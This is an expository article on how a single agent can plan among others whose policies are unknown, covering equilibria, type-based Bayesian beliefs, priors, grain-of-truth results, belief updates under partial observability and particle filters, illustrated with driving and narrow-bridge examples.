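# Planning among agents with unknown policies by turning a game into a decision process over beliefs

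## The problem of acting among agents whose policies are unknown

Planning among agents with unknown policies means choosing actions for one agent that shares an environment with others and does not know how they choose theirs. The problem arises in driving, automated trading and robotic care, among other areas. A standard way to solve it is to treat it as a single-agent problem in which the other agents' policies are hidden, but the agent can gradually infer them.

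Driving is the usual example. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) starts from an autonomous car that must reach its destination among other cars, some driven by humans and some perhaps by another company's software. In 2009, one of Google's test cars sat at a four-way stop for far too long because human drivers kept inching forward to gauge what the others would do, according to Autoblog (2015), which relayed a New York Times report. The newspaper's own article, *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem* (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015), described manoeuvres that were correct but more cautious than those of the surrounding traffic. By 2025 the project had become a company named Waymo and was making its cars less cautious. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quoted Waymo's aim of making the cars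 "confidently assertive" and reported that they will now cross a double line to pass a stopped delivery truck.

A fixed driving style, whether timid or bold, works well with some drivers and not others. The car at the junction lacks a way to find out what kind of driver it is facing and to act sensibly in the meantime.

The *planner* is the agent that has to choose, and the *other agents* are everyone else. An agent's *history* is everything it has seen and done so far, such as "I stopped, the car on my left crept forward, I waited, it crept forward again". A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history, such as "wait as long as any other car is moving".

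### Why an equilibrium does not settle what to do

Game theory models this situation as a *stochastic game*. At each step, several agents act at once, each receives its own reward, and the next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions. Two cars approaching a junction are an example, since their positions a second from now depend on how both drivers accelerate and brake. If each agent has only its own partial view, the model is a *partially observable stochastic game* (POSG). For example, two drivers on either side of a parked lorry see different stretches of road. A policy in a POSG can use only the agent's own history of observations and actions (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

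A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent the most against a particular policy of the other agents. Going first is a best response to a driver who always brakes. Several policies may tie, so *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) defines the best response as a set. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others.

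Computing an equilibrium and playing one's own part in it works well for two players whose interests are strictly opposed, as in chess or two-player poker, because the equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least the value of the game whatever the opponent does. Road users' interests are not strictly opposed, so an equilibrium policy does not give them this guarantee.

For example, suppose going first while the other driver waits is worth 3, waiting while the other goes is worth 1, both waiting is worth 0, and both going is worth −10. "I go, you wait" and "you go, I wait" are both equilibria. In a third, each driver goes with probability 3/14 and gets an average payoff of about 0.2. If each driver plays the equilibrium that favours themselves, they will crash, and if each plays the one that favours the other, both will wait, like Google's car. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021)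 gives the general result that players who pick different equilibria can do arbitrarily badly even if every equilibrium has high payoffs. The problem remains when agents share a goal. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a central planner can compute the best joint action for a team, but agents choosing separately still do not know which of several equally good joint actions their partners have in mind.

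Longer interactions add more equilibria. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) gives the example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If the players' policies ignore the past, the only equilibrium is for both to always defect. If each player can remember one round, tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) is also an equilibrium, provided the players care enough about later rounds.

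The other agents may also not be playing an equilibrium. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) raises the question of where players would get correct beliefs about each other in a game they play only once. Drivers as a population do have long practice, and the rules of the road are a convention that settles who goes first at most junctions. The planner's difficulty arises when those rules don't cover a situation or somebody ignores them.

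In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) had nine pairs of people drive towards a point where two lanes became one. The simulator gave neither driver the right of way and let them communicate only through the motion of their cars. The starting conditions always led to a collision unless somebody changed speed. In one pair the left driver usually braked and the right driver barely reacted, but the same pair could merge in either order within a single condition, and 28 of the 990 trials ended in a crash. A randomised equilibrium could also produce mixed outcomes and a few crashes, so these results alone do not rule one out. Siebinga and colleagues object to the assumptions behind game-theoretic models of merging, which have drivers maximising utility rationally and never communicating, because real drivers signal constantly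 with speed and position. The study is weak evidence about motorways, since it had only eighteen participants and they could not steer, but the objection is common. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, lists ambiguity over which equilibrium to select, and the need to allow for bounded rationality, among the weaknesses of such models.

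Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) add, in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, that an equilibrium prescribes behaviour for all the agents, but the planner controls only one.

Agents trained in the same way sometimes converge on the same equilibrium, but not always. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, policies that score well together fail with partners trained separately, a result that *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) traces to 2020. In driving, however, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that agents from five independent training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write their policies as code and improve them by self-play, and got the best results so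 far on two benchmarks of cooperation with unseen partners. These results may shrink the problem among machines. But the driving agents all came from one training method, and for Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave their agents the conventions of human players in plain language. A planner can't assume that a stranger at a junction shares its training method or its conventions, though it can still use an equilibrium as one of several guesses about what the stranger will do.

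### When the planner knows the others' policy

At the other extreme, if the planner knows exactly what policy the other agents follow and everyone can see the state, the game reduces to a problem with one decision-maker.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a single-agent decision problem with a visible state, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Garrido-Merchán's example is a slippery corridor of three cells, L, M and R. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering R gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The agent maximises its expected *discounted return*, the sum of its rewards with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third move ($t = 2$) adds 0.81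 to the return.

Write $s$ for the state, $a$ for the planner's action and $a'$ for the joint action of the others. Since the prime belongs to the others, $s^+$ will stand for the next state. The game has transition probabilities $T(s^+ \mid s, a, a')$ and pays the planner $R(s, a, a')$. If the others choose $a'$ with known probability $\pi(a' \mid s)$, the planner can average over what they will do:

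$$T_\pi(s^+ \mid s, a) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, T(s^+ \mid s, a, a'), \qquad R_\pi(s, a) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, R(s, a, a').$$

Nothing on the left-hand sides mentions another agent. The states, the planner's actions, $T_\pi$, $R_\pi$ and $\gamma$ make up an ordinary MDP, whose optimal value function satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R_\pi(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s^+} T_\pi(s^+ \mid s, a)\, V(s^+) \Big],$$

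and any policy that always takes a maximising action is a best response to $\pi$.

In the slippery corridor this gives $V(M) = 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times V(M)$, so $V(M) \approx 0.976$, and the same calculation one cell back gives $V(L) \approx 0.857$. If the floor is dry but a stranger in the corridor blocks the way with probability 0.2 at each step, the sum over $a'$ again produces 0.8 and 0.2. Every value stays the same, so the planner faces the same problem as on the slippery floor.

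The stranger's policy there depended only on the current state. Zhu and Lin's paper on constant-memory strategies proves that the planner also needs no memory and no randomness against such policies. If the others' policy depends on the last $K$ steps, the planner adds those steps to the state and gets an MDP again. Tit-for-tat copies the planner's last move, so $K = 1$ and the state is that move. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. At $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating forever earns 30, defecting forever earns 14, and alternating earns about 26. A planner that left its last move out of the state would miss the reason to cooperate, which is that tit-for-tat answers defection with defection.

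Garrido-Merchán warns that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exact while their policies stay fixed but fails when they are learning. This warning applies to an MDP whose state is $s$ alone. If the other agents learn from experience by a fixed rule, their behavior is still a function of the history, so including the whole history in the state restores the MDP, although the state then grows at every step.

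### Treating an unknown policy as a hidden state

The planner usually does not know $\pi$, but the theory of hidden states covers this case with little change. A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see and must infer from observations. For example, a sensor might report which of two rooms holds an object and be correct 85% of the time. The agent's *belief* is its probability distribution over whatever it cannot see. If the agent starts from even odds, one reading of "left" raises the probability it assigns to the left-hand room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97.

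A *type* is one candidate policy that another agent might follow throughout the interaction. "Always brakes" and "never brakes" are two types of driver. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 to analyse games in which the players lack information about each other. He assumed that the players all knew how likely each type was. Albrecht and colleagues drop that assumption and treat a type as a black-box program that takes the history and returns a probability for each action.

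The main idea is to treat uncertainty about a policy like uncertainty about a hidden state. The planner cannot see the other agent's type $\theta$, just as it cannot see which room holds the object. The visible state and the type together, $(s, \theta)$, form the state of a POMDP. The other agent's actions serve as sensor readings, because different types take them with different probabilities. If the planner knew $\theta$, it would face the known-policy MDP above. Since it doesn't, it keeps a belief $b$ over the types, updates it after each action it sees, and plans using both $s$ and $b$. Its own actions can then both make progress and reveal information about the other agent's type. For example, inching forward at a junction gains a metre and also draws a reaction from the other driver.

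Averaging the types into one policy and solving a single MDP is not enough, because the average leaves out what the planner can learn by watching the other agents. Suppose one driver flips a coin at every junction to decide whether to brake, and another is equally likely to be an always-braker or a never-braker. Both have a one-half chance of braking at the first meeting. If the second driver brakes, the planner knows that driver will always brake, but seeing the coin-flipper brake doesn't help it predict the coin-flipper's next move. Zhu and Lin's constant-memory paper proves more generally that a mixture of policies may match no single constant-memory policy, and that the best response to it may need more memory than any fixed length provides and is hard to compute. Much of the work on this method deals with these memory and computation demands.

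The same approach works when the state is also hidden. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023) shows that a POSG becomes a POMDP for any one agent once the other agents' joint policy is fixed, so an unknown type is one more hidden variable alongside the state.

### An encounter on a narrow bridge

The calculations will use a small example. The planner and one other agent arrive at opposite ends of a bridge too narrow for both. The encounter lasts at most two steps. At each step, the planner picks one of three actions and the other agent simultaneously either yields or does not.

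| Planner's action | Reward if the other yields | Reward if it does not | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 | The encounter ends |
| Detour | +2 | +2 | The encounter ends |
| Wait | −1 | −1 | The planner sees what the other did, and moves to the second step if it was the first |

Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$, which causes no problems over two steps), so the return is their sum. Waiting at the second step lowers the return by 1 and has no benefit, since the encounter is then over.

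The other agent is either courteous, yielding with probability 0.9, or pushy, yielding with probability 0.1. Its type stays the same for the whole encounter, but it chooses independently at each step, so a courteous agent that has just failed to yield will still yield with probability 0.9 next time. The planner knows these probabilities but not the type. It assigns probability $p$ to the other agent being courteous.

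In the notation above, $s$ is the step that the encounter has reached, which the planner can see; $a$ is Cross, Detour or Wait; $a'$ is yielding or not; and $\theta$ is courteous or pushy. With only two types, the belief $b$ reduces to the single number $p$. The model omits the other agent's rewards because the planner needs only the probabilities of that agent's actions. Neither type reacts to anything the planner does. In their work on single-agent planning, Zhu and Lin make a weaker assumption, that the other agents respond to the current state, which the planner's moves can change, but ignore the history and do not learn during play. They call even that a strong assumption.

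## Choosing the candidate policies and the prior

The bridge example comes with two candidate policies, courteous and pushy. In a real problem the designer has to supply the candidates, and the planner can never assign any probability to a policy missing from their list. No list can include every policy, because even an agent with a single yes-or-no decision has uncountably many, one for each probability of choosing yes.

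### What to put on the list

The simplest candidates are *stationary policies*, which Zhu and Lin assume. Their action probabilities depend only on the current state, so each policy is a table with one row per state. A stationary policy cannot react to the planner's earlier actions unless the state records them. Without that record, it cannot represent tit-for-tat or a driver who lets one car through and then insists on going next.

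A designer can also let the probabilities depend on recent events. *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents* (2013) conditions them on the $d$ most recent interactions. But the tables grow fast with $d$. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions per step, so three steps of memory give 15,625 possible sequences of joint actions for every state.

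*Finite-state controllers* represent long memory more compactly. A controller has a few internal memory states, an action (or a distribution over actions) for each, and a rule for moving between them as events occur. For example, a controller with three memory states can represent a player who forgives one defection but never a second, however far apart the two are. No fixed window of recent steps can represent this player. But the number of controllers grows quickly with the number of memory states. If each agent has two actions, and the controllers are deterministic, start in a given memory state and react to the planner's last action, there are 64 controllers with two memory states, 5,832 with three and 1,048,576 with four. Many behave identically, but the designer still has to pick a few that seem plausible, and these may not include the agent's actual policy.

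Another option is to replace the list with a continuum. Suppose the agent at the bridge yields with some fixed probability that the planner does not know. The usual prior over such probabilities is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which amounts to a set of imaginary earlier observations. The planner starts with a count $\alpha_k$ for each action $k$, adds the number of times $n_k$ that it has seen that action, and predicts

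$$P(\text{next action is } k) = \frac{\alpha_k + n_k}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + n_j)}.$$

With one imaginary yield and one imaginary refusal, a single real refusal lowers the predicted chance of yielding from 1/2 to 1/3, and ten refusals lower it to 1/12. An agent that keeps such counts and plays a best response to them is using *fictitious play*, a procedure from 1951. Fictitious play can also be one of the candidate policies, as a guess about how the other agent treats the planner. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) lists fictitious play and finite-state controllers among the models of an agent that does not plan.

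Counting takes very little computation, but it misses patterns. An agent that strictly alternates between yielding and refusing appears to choose at random with equal probability. With many states, the planner also needs separate counts for each, and what it learns at one junction doesn't help at the next. *A General Framework* partly removes this restriction by dropping the Dirichlet requirement. It proves that if a finite set of parameters can represent the prior, a finite set can also represent the *posterior*, the belief after some observations. A designer could then link all junctions through one unknown parameter, such as the agent's level of impatience.

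If the other agents are travelling somewhere, the designer can instead base the candidate policies on their possible destinations. In Zhu and Lin's experiments, agents move around a grid towards goals that the planner cannot see. For each other agent, the planner creates one type per empty cell. Each type follows a shortest path to its cell, but makes a random move with a small probability $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, a single observed step that is on no shortest path to a cell practically eliminates that cell as the goal.

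These types leave out agents whose goals are not places, such as those Zhu and Lin programmed to sometimes chase the planner. They also fit ordinary travellers imperfectly, because the shortest paths ignore other agents. When a traveller steps aside to avoid a collision, the planner can only explain the step as a random move or a different destination.

Finally, the designer can assemble a library of more complicated policies. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht and colleagues name three sources: experts who write policies by hand, programs that generate them from the problem description, and machine learning on records of past behaviour. Other researchers train policies separately, often by reinforcement learning, and use them as types. In *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning*, Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter (2023) plan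 against a set of possible behaviours in large environments that the planner only partly observes. A trained policy may react to the history in ways nobody would think to write down. But a trained library contains only the policies that training produced, and the Hanabi results suggest that a library from one run could easily lack the conventions of another.

A candidate policy may itself be a planner with beliefs, as in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011). The planning agent must then form beliefs about that planner's beliefs.

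### Several agents at once

With more than one other agent, the planner is uncertain about a *joint type*, which assigns a type to each of them. If each of the $n-1$ other agents has $k$ candidate types, there are $k^{n-1}$ joint types. This number quickly becomes unmanageable on Zhu and Lin's test maps. The last column of the table gives how many numbers the planner stores if it keeps a separate belief about each agent.

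| Agents | Map | Types per other agent | Joint types | Stored with separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 8 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 12 × 12 | 85 | 614,125 | 255 |
| 20 | 18 × 18 | 218 | about 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 4,142 |
| 50 | 32 × 32 | 818 | about 5 × 10¹⁴² | 40,082 |

Keeping a separate belief about each agent is exact only if the agents' types are independent, meaning that the probability of a joint type is the product of the individual probabilities. Zhu and Lin assume this, and so does *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (2021), which writes the prior over the others' policies as a product over agents. Agents with independent types can still interact, since each agent's policy may depend on everything the other agents have done.

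Independent beliefs cannot represent correlation between the types. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which two agents receive new types at every step, each either "play A" or "play B", and never the same one. A planner with independent beliefs correctly learns that each agent is equally likely to have either type. It therefore gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, including the two that never occur, and more observations do not correct this. With a belief over joint types, the planner would learn the pattern, but the computation would grow exponentially with the number of agents.

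Keeping independent beliefs about each agent does less harm when types stay fixed throughout, because the planner can still learn about each agent from that agent's own actions, only more slowly. If two cars run the same company's software, seeing one of them brake ought to change what the planner expects from the other, but with independent beliefs it doesn't. One way around this is to define each type for a whole team, as Bowling and McCracken did in 2005 with "play books", in which each play specifies a policy for every member.

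Independence also reduces the computation needed for planning less than it reduces storage. The planner can predict the next joint action by multiplying its predictions for each agent, but a method that solves the game separately against every joint type must still solve $k^{n-1}$ games.

### The prior

The designer must also assign each candidate type a probability before the planner has observed anything. Most experiments use a *uniform prior*, which gives every type the same probability. These probabilities depend on which types the designer lists. In the bridge example, adding a third type that yields with probability 0.15 raises the prior probability of meeting an agent that rarely yields from 1/2 to 2/3, although nobody has learned anything about who uses the bridge.

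In a very short encounter, the prior determines the decision. If the bridge encounter lasted only one step, crossing would earn $16p - 8$ on average and the detour would earn 2, so the planner should cross only if $p$ is above 0.625. In a longer interaction, one might expect the evidence to outweigh the prior.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy tested that expectation in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (AAAI 2015). They used 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each, in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. The players have the same favorite outcome in 21 of the games and different favorites in the other 57. The planner had ten candidate types, always including the true one. Three generators produced the types: rules for leading, following and punishing; decision trees bred by an evolutionary algorithm; and small neural networks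 bred the same way. The planner looked 1, 3 or 5 steps ahead.

The planner played each game ten times against each of three opponents. Games against a randomly generated type lasted 100 rounds. Games against a fictitious player, and against a variant that keeps separate counts for each previous joint action, lasted 10,000 rounds. Against these two, the researchers used only the 48 games in which the opponent had no single action that was best whatever the planner did.

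They compared ten priors. One was uniform, and another was random and nearly ruled out half the types. Four "value" priors weighted each type by what the players would earn if the planner played optimally against it. The *utility prior*, for instance, uses the planner's own earnings raised to the tenth power. The last four came from linear programs that minimise the worst expected loss from planning against the wrong type.

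The planner often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. The prior still affected payoffs thousands of rounds later because different priors led to different opening moves, and the opponent adapted to those moves. Many of the payoff differences were statistically significant but not large. In the three plotted examples, the average payoffs were within about 0.2 of each other on a scale from 1 to 4.

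Looking further ahead could shrink or enlarge the prior's effect. A planner that looks far enough ahead recovers from a poor opening, which makes the prior matter less. But the types sometimes differ only in what they do several rounds later. A planner that looks one step ahead then opens the same way under every prior, while one that looks somewhat further detects the differences, so its opening depends on the prior. Computation grows exponentially with depth, so a planner often cannot look far enough ahead for the effect to fade.

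The value priors also had consistent effects. The utility prior reliably raised the planner's own payoffs, even though there was no evidence that the favoured types were more likely. The random prior had no consistent effect, so concentrating on fewer types does not explain the gain. The researchers compare the effect to optimism in the face of uncertainty. The planner starts by acting as though it faces a profitable opponent, does well if that is true, and soon corrects itself if not. They conclude that a program could compute priors so that the designer doesn't have to choose them.

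That conclusion is risky outside repeated games. On the bridge, optimal play earns 8 against a courteous agent and 2 against a pushy one. The utility prior therefore favours courteous by $(8/2)^{10}$, or about a million to one, and the planner crosses at once. If the agent is pushy, crossing loses 8 on average. In a repeated game the planner would lose reward for a few rounds and then recover, but the bridge encounter ends before it can.

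### When the list contains the truth

A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the policies that the other agents actually follow. The phrase comes from work on games in which players learn about each other. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered an infinitely repeated game in which each player starts with beliefs about the others' policies, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises expected payoff. They assumed a condition somewhat weaker than a grain of truth, that any event with positive probability in actual play also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. They proved that the players' predictions then become arbitrarily accurate over time. Since each player responds optimally to these predictions, play ends up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

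Albrecht and colleagues extended the prediction half of this theorem to games with changing states and a single learning planner. If each agent's type is fixed and among the candidates, and every candidate type has a positive prior, the planner eventually predicts future play with arbitrary accuracy. The other agents don't need to be rational or to learn.

Both results hold only in the long run, without a guarantee of when the predictions become good. They also cover only predictions about the play that occurs. A driver who is convinced that everyone on the bridge is pushy takes the detour every day, correctly predicts that it will be quiet, and never discovers that crossing would have been fine. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a similar trap for agents that must also learn the rules of the game. If a wrong action can do permanent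 damage, an optimal Bayesian agent may avoid it forever and never gather the evidence that would correct its prior.

Kalai and Lehrer's condition is harder to meet when every player is a Bayesian planner, because the set of candidate policies must then contain the best responses to beliefs over that same set. Leike and colleagues illustrate this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the policies "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then always defect", one for each $t$, together with the version that never defects first. The optimal reply to any prior over this set is also in the set, but this stops being true if tit-for-tat is added. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) gives simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

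Leike and colleagues avoided the problem by constructing a very large set that contains every policy a computer could carry out, along with the optimal replies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied one. A program can approximate the policies in this set, but no one can tell at any point how close the approximation is. The result shows that such a set can exist, but a designer modelling a junction still has to write a short list of policies, which may not include the true one.

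### When the truth is missing

Suppose the planner meets the same agent at the bridge every day, has one step to decide, and always learns afterwards whether the agent yielded. The candidates are still courteous (0.9) and pushy (0.1), but the agent actually yields 55% of the time.

To update its belief, the planner multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that type gave to the observed action, then rescales. Each yield multiplies the odds in favour of "courteous" by 9, and each refusal divides them by 9. If the agent yields on 55 days out of 100, even odds become $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion to one for "courteous". The planner now crosses every day and expects to earn 8, but it actually earns 1 on average. A planner that never updated its even prior would have taken the detour and earned 2, so learning made things worse in this case.

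When an agent draws its actions independently from a fixed distribution, the posterior settles on the candidate that gives the observed actions the highest average log-probability, which is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This measure ignores rewards. "Courteous" is the closer candidate whenever the true yielding rate is above 0.5, but crossing beats the detour only above 0.6. At rates between 0.5 and 0.6, the planner becomes increasingly certain of "courteous", for which the best response is to cross, even though the detour is better.

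Wrong candidates are not always harmful. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which an agent plays left, right, left, right, and a planner must match it once. The planner's candidates are "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Both are wrong about half the time, but both predict "right" at the second step, so the planner succeeds there. If its only candidate is instead "right, left, right, left", the planner expects to succeed at every step but always plays the opposite of the agent, so it never matches it. Albrecht and colleagues call type sets that can trap a planner in such a cycle *critical*.

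A common remedy is to add a candidate that acts at random, which on the bridge means yielding half the time. If the true rate of yielding is 0.55, this type fits better than "courteous", so the posterior concentrates on it and the planner correctly takes the detour. But the random type remains the best fit up to a true rate of about 0.73, so at 0.7 the planner still takes the detour, which earns 2, when crossing would earn 4. Adding types that yield at rates of 0.3 and 0.7 would help in both cases.

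Including a random type also keeps the Bayesian update well defined. If every candidate is deterministic and has made a wrong prediction, all their probabilities are zero and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Zhu and Lin's $\varepsilon$ of random movement helps in the same way, because no single odd step can then permanently rule out the true goal.

Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a model that learns during play, such as one that counts the agent's actions. If this model is guaranteed to learn the agent's true behaviour, the posterior gradually shifts towards it and the planner escapes the cycle. On the bridge, the Dirichlet counts from earlier would work. After 55 yields in 100, the predicted yielding rate is 56/102, or about 0.55, and the planner takes the detour.

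The belief only compares the candidates with one another, so here it favors one by 3.5 billion to one even though none is correct. Comparing the leading candidate with the record reveals the error. A courteous agent should yield about 90 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 3, so the observed 55 is almost twelve standard deviations away. The rewards also reveal it, since the planner expects 8 per crossing and receives 1. Albrecht and colleagues built a statistical test of this kind that runs during the interaction, and report high accuracy with little computation. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, such tests replace the fixed list of candidates. Each player holds a hypothesis about the others, checks it often against their recent actions, and adopts a new one when it fails.

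## Updating the belief from what the planner sees

The planner revises its belief with Bayes' rule. Suppose it sees the state $s$ and the joint action $a'$ that the other agents take there. Its new belief in type $\theta$ is

$$b^+(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\tilde\theta} \pi_{\tilde\theta}(a' \mid s)\, b(\tilde\theta)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)$ is the probability that type $\theta$ takes $a'$ in $s$. If the types react to the past, the history replaces $s$. The denominator is the probability that the planner gave to $a'$ before seeing it. The planner's own action and the transition probabilities don't appear, because they are the same for every type and cancel.

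On the bridge, if the planner starts from $p = 0.5$ and the other agent yields, the planner's belief that the agent is courteous becomes $0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9$. If the agent refuses, the belief becomes 0.1. A planner that waits through both steps and sees two yields ends at $0.81/0.82$, or about 0.988. One yield and one refusal, in either order, return the belief to 0.5.

With several other agents whose types are independent, the planner can apply the rule to each agent separately, and the beliefs remain independent.

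### Actions seen through a sensor

Now suppose the planner watches the other agent through a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The planner has to consider both things the agent might really have done, so it sums over them:

$$b^+(\theta) \propto b(\theta) \sum_{a'} P(o \mid a')\, \pi_\theta(a' \mid s),$$

where $o$ is the sensor reading and $\propto$ means "proportional to", with the same rescaling as before. A courteous agent produces a reading of "yield" with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, and a pushy one with probability 0.26. From even odds, one apparent yield therefore raises the belief only to 0.74. A second raises it to 0.89, so two readings are worth about as much as one clear view. A planner that mistook the reading for the action would jump to 0.9 at once and be overconfident.

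### When the other agents have private information

The sensor hid only the other agent's action. In a partially observable stochastic game, the other agents also act on observations that the planner doesn't see.

Suppose fog hides the middle of the bridge from the planner but not from the other agent. A cyclist is there with probability 0.2, and both types always yield to a cyclist. With no cyclist there, the types behave as before. The planner sees the other agent yield.

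| Cyclist? | Type | Prior | Probability of yielding | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Courteous | 0.10 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Yes | Pushy | 0.10 | 1 | 0.167 |
| No | Courteous | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.600 |
| No | Pushy | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.067 |

The belief in "courteous" rises to 0.77 and the belief in a cyclist rises from 0.2 to 0.33. If the fog then lifts and the bridge is empty, the belief in "courteous" rises to 0.9. If the fog lifts and there is a cyclist, it falls back to 0.5, since any driver would have stopped. The planner needs the joint belief over the state and the type to make these updates, because it could not compute them from 0.77 and 0.33 alone.

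The other agent's type and the present state are still not enough to predict its next action, because the action also depends on what the agent has seen and done. For example, it may have seen a cyclist who has since left, and may wait another step in case a second one follows. The planner's belief is therefore a distribution over triples $(s, \theta, h')$, where $h'$ denotes the private histories of the other agents. Schwartz and colleagues call these triples history-policy-states.

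It starts with $b(s, \theta, h') = b_0(s)\,\rho(\theta)$ for the empty history, where $b_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $\rho$ the prior over types. At each step the planner takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, while the others take $a'$ and receive $o'$. Let $Z(o, o' \mid s^+, a, a')$ be the probability of those observations. The update is

$$b^+(s^+, \theta, h'a'o') = \frac{\pi_\theta(a' \mid h')\, \sum_s Z(o, o' \mid s^+, a, a')\, T(s^+ \mid s, a, a')\, b(s, \theta, h')}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

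Here $h'a'o'$ is the old history with the new action and observation added. The numerator multiplies four things:

- the old belief in the triple;
- the probability that type $\theta$ would act this way after history $h'$;
- the probability that the world would then move to $s^+$;
- the probability that everyone would see what they saw.

The sum runs over the old states that could have led to $s^+$. The denominator is the numerator summed over all new triples. The type is the same on both sides because it doesn't change. To get the belief about the type alone, the planner sums the belief over $s$ and $h'$.

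After this update, the planner's beliefs about the agents are no longer independent. Suppose two drivers both yield in the fog. A cyclist that the planner can't see would explain both. If the planner then learns that one driver is pushy, a cyclist becomes more likely, which changes its belief about the other driver.

The state and the type come from fixed sets, but the set of histories grows. If the other agents have $|A'|$ joint actions and $|O'|$ joint observations, there are up to $(|A'|\,|O'|)^t$ histories after $t$ steps. In one of Schwartz and colleagues' test problems, a chase on a grid, each agent has 4 actions and 64 possible observations. That allows 256 histories after one step, 65,536 after two and about $10^{24}$ after ten. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines the same kind of belief for each player and concludes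 that the unbounded growth in histories makes exact computation intractable over an infinite horizon. With continuous observations, such as distances, there are infinitely many histories after a single step. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) keeps one joint distribution over states and histories, because it would be impossible to store a separate belief for every history a player might have.

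The designer can sometimes avoid this growth by using finite-state controllers as types. A controller's current memory state determines how it will act, so the planner can track that memory state instead of $h'$, and the belief stays the same size however long the interaction lasts. Trained neural networks, which Schwartz and colleagues used as types, usually don't allow this shortcut.

### Particle filters

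A *particle filter* replaces the exact belief with $K$ guesses, called particles. Each particle consists of a state, a type and a private history for the other agents. The belief in a type is the share of particles with that type.

The simplest filter needs only a simulator of the environment. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, used it with particles that were single states, and Schwartz and colleagues extended it to triples. After each real step, the planner repeats the following until it has $K$ new particles:

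1. Pick an old particle $(s, \theta, h')$ at random.
2. Draw an action $a'$ for the others from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h')$.
3. Run the simulator from $s$ with the planner's real action and $a'$. It returns a next state and an observation for every agent.
4. If the planner's simulated observation matches the real one, keep $(s^+, \theta, h'a'o')$. Otherwise discard it.

Silver and Veness note that the particle approximation approaches the true belief as $K$ grows. The planner doesn't have to list all the possible histories, because each particle contains just one.

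The number of simulations needed depends on how unlikely the real observation is. On the bridge with even odds, half of the simulations produce a yield, so 1,000 new particles take about 2,000 simulations. If the real observation had a probability of one in a million, the same number of particles would take about a billion. Observations this unlikely are common when the observation space is large. In *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs*, Galesloot, Simão and colleagues (2023) study teams under central control that pool their observations. They note that a match becomes rarer with every agent added, because all the individual observations have to match.

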